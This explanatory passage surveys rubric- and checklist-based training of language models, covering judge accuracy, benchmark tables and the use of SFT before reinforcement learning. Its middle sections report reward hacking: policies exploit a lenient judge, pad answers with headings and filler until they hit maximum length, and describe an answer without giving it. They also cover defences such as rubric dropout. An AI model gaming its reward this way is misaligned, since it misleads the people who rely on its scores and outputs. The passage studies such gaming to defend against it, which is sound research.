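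*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses imperfect answers to write the criteria. Qwen models of different sizes answered 130,000 instructions from real chats, and a much larger Qwen model listed ways the answers could fail, each written as a yes-or-no question with a weight. In a manual check of 50 instructions, the researchers preferred these checklists 56% of the time and checklists based on the instruction alone 38% of the time. Training on the checklists made from answers also gave better results on two of three tests.

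### Checklists against SFT

The larger Qwen model then scored two answers to each instruction on every question in the checklist. A program also checked exact requirements, such as including a certain word. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with DPO.

One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation about 95 and the fragments 0. In this case, the program also gave both full marks, a mistake the judge avoided with the checklist.

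The researchers started from two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions and one that had only been pretrained. The first three tests in the table measure how well answers meet specific requirements. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's.

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
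|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained | None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| Instruction-trained | SFT | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 |
| Instruction-trained | Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |
| Pretrained only | None | 38.7 | 74.8 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| Pretrained only | SFT | 43.1 | 79.5 | 55.8 | 8.8 |
| Pretrained only | Checklists | 46.2 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 19.4 |

For the instruction-trained model, SFT on the larger model's answers lowered every score, while training with checklists raised them all. But the model's developers had already trained it extensively, and imitating another model may have undone some of that training. The pretrained model gives a fairer comparison, and its results are closer. SFT did better on FollowBench, while checklists did slightly better on InFoBench and clearly better on Arena-Hard, though neither method improved on the model's original Arena-Hard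 score.

Despite the paper's title, checklists did not beat reward models on every benchmark. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, gave a much higher AlpacaEval score than training with checklists (44.8% against 36.2%) but lower scores on IFEval and FollowBench. Skywork did worse on those two even though it was better at predicting which of two answers people prefer, so this ability alone does not determine how well a model learns from a score.

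### How reliable the judges are

Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that doctors had approved with deliberately worsened versions, and used judge models of several sizes to score them. Every model picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest models improved most.

Model judges still make mistakes when deciding whether a reply meets a single criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three of the strongest models then available. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, agreed on 92% of both. The panel can also be wrong, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with each other.

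The weaker judges mostly erred by being too generous. In 20% of its decisions on scientific criteria, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel refused, and in only 4% it refused credit that the panel gave. Generous mistakes are more dangerous in training than strict ones, because the policy learns to repeat whatever earns credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases of undeserved credit into three types. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply had left unsaid. In the other 29%, the reply was only loosely related to what the criterion required. In the essay example, a judge might count "Many magazines publish essays" as a next step. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both models.

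### How policies game a rubric

Like the reward model in the summary experiments, a rubric can be over-optimised. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. The model evidently exploited the weaker judge's mistakes more and more as training went on.

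Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a newer Qwen model. On medical questions unlike those in training, the score from GPT-4o-mini as judge kept rising to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31% after 240 steps and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Many criteria were general, such as being well organised, and the model learned to fill its answers with headings and placeholder lists. By the end, every science answer ran to the maximum length.

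A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but about one point less accurate, one point less relevant and three points less concise.

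The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding something. It's easy to list facts an answer should mention, but much harder to list all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Even in the rubrics doctors wrote for HealthBench, 76% of the weight rewards including something.

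This casts some doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' comparison with SFT, since HealthBench would also give higher scores to long, comprehensive answers. They also tried including criteria that warn about common mistakes, but training with and without them gave the same score, 37.2%, perhaps because models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter.

The essay rubric is better balanced, with 6 of its 10 points for avoiding blame and falsehood. But a policy could still score 1.0 by writing five paragraphs of sympathy and eight next steps, which a reader would find exhausting.

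### Defences against gaming

The checklist researchers saw an early form of gaming, in which their model sometimes described the answer it would give instead of giving it. They added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, contain no unnecessary material, and use a suitable tone.

Yang and colleagues instead removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all replies to a prompt. If this removed the "next step" criterion from the essay rubric, "That must sting. I'm sorry" would score 1.0, and the offer to find another magazine would score 0.75. A policy that added a next step to every reply would gain nothing from doing so at that training step.

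For the largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28% to 30% in medicine and from 50% to 57% in science. Scores still fell after their peak, but by less, and the peaks barely changed. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping each one independently. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight, so the requirement usually still affects the score.

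Stopping training when the panel's score peaks would avoid much of the damage, but the training judge's score doesn't show when that happens. The stronger judge's score does, but that judge costs about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers dropped when the rubric was removed. This gap shrank while the model was learning to meet the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

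*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a judge known biases, which let them identify when a policy began to exploit those biases.

When part of an answer can be checked, a program can provide some of the reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a complement to such checks, because a correct final answer reveals little about the reasoning behind it. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to find the best explanation of some evidence. A third of the reward comes from a check of the final answer, and the rest comes from a judge that assesses whether the reasoning covers the evidence and proceeds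 from it to the explanation. The researchers chose these two criteria partly because padding and hedging do little to satisfy them. Across four models, accuracy on new tasks was 2.7 points higher on average than when only correct answers were rewarded.

### SFT as a first stage

As with "I don't know", a reward has no effect on replies the model never writes. Suppose a reply scores 1 if it is usable and 0 if not, and the model writes a group of eight replies per prompt. If 1% of its replies are usable, 92% of the groups contain none. Every reply in those groups scores 0, so the model learns nothing from them. If SFT first raises the share of usable replies to 30%, only 6% of groups contain none. Rubrics reduce the problem by giving partial credit, but the judge still needs a reply it can read and score.

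Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards with GRPO*, used SFT for this purpose. They split the heart questions from Gunjal and colleagues' medical data evenly between SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT taught a 14-billion-parameter pretrained Qwen model to put its reasoning and its final answer between separate markers. Without it, the model did not produce this format reliably enough for the researchers to calculate rewards.

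After both stages, accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions rose from 36% to 50%, close to the 51% scored by GPT-OSS-120B, the training judge. The researchers did not report a score after SFT alone, so some of the gain may come from the format or the written answers. They also trained versions with Gunjal and colleagues' two reward calculations, which reached only 40% and 41%. If those versions had the same SFT stage, the design of the reward accounts for at least 9 of the 14 points.

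A clinician reviewed 56 of the model's answers and found 61% acceptable. The clinician called only one unsafe, but judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if a patient acted on them without further advice. Only one answer contained a wrong fact. The most common fault was failing to ask for information about the patient, which is easy to miss with a rubric that mainly lists facts to include.

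SFT also takes much less compute than reinforcement learning with a judge, because it processes each written answer once per pass and needs no scores. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 replies per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria. At that rate, one pass through 20,000 prompts requires about 2.4 million decisions if the judge considers each criterion separately. The checklist researchers needed about four days to grade their answers on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, and three hours to train the model. They averaged 25 scores for each requirement. Using five cut the grading time by more than half with little loss on two tests, but gave less consistent gains on the hardest instructions.

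These drawbacks are a reason to use SFT until the model's own attempts are worth scoring. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues describe methods that switch from SFT to reinforcement learning automatically. One uses reinforcement learning when the model's attempts are going well and returns to training on written answers when they are not. Another has the model complete a written answer from its beginning, then applies SFT to the given part and reinforcement learning to the part the model wrote.
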